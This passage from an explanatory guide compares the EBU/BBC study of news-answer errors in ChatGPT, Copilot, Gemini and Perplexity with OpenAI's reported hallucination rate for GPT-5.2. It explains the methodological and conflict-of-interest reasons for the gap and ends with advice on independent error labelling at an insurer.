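Everyone who measures an error rate has some interest in the result. OpenAI sells the models it grades. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has the opposite interest, because chatbots draw on its members' journalism and compete for their audience.

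For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, October 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

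Two months later, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 on current events with browsing. Differences in method could explain most of the gap between 45% and 1%. The journalists counted answers, while OpenAI probably counted claims. The journalists also included missing context and bad attribution, neither of which is a factual error about the news itself. They tested consumer products from four companies in mid-2025, while OpenAI tested a newer model that reasons before it answers. The closest comparison is between the 20% of answers in which the journalists found major accuracy problems and the 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers on all subjects that had a major error, but the questions and graders were still different.

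The broadcasters' interest doesn't make their findings wrong. They notice false attributions because their names are on them, and OpenAI's published measure doesn't count such errors separately. But the broadcasters also chose the questions and decided what was significant, so the 45% comes from questions that journalists thought worth asking, not a random sample of what people ask chatbots about the news.

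The study followed an earlier round in 2025, in which the BBC alone tested the same four assistants and found significant problems in 51% of answers. The drop from 51% to 45% doesn't establish a trend, because 21 other broadcasters had joined by the second round. The EBU instead compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds and found some improvement but still many errors. It also said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

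The same conflict arises inside a company when the team that built the assistant also grades it. At the insurer, the claims department should write the sentence that defines an error and label the answers, since it deals with the customers who relied on them. Someone outside both teams can relabel 50 of the 400 answers each month without seeing the first labels. The insurer should also settle the definition, the sample sizes and the limits on the chart before the first result comes in, while nobody knows whom a change would favour.
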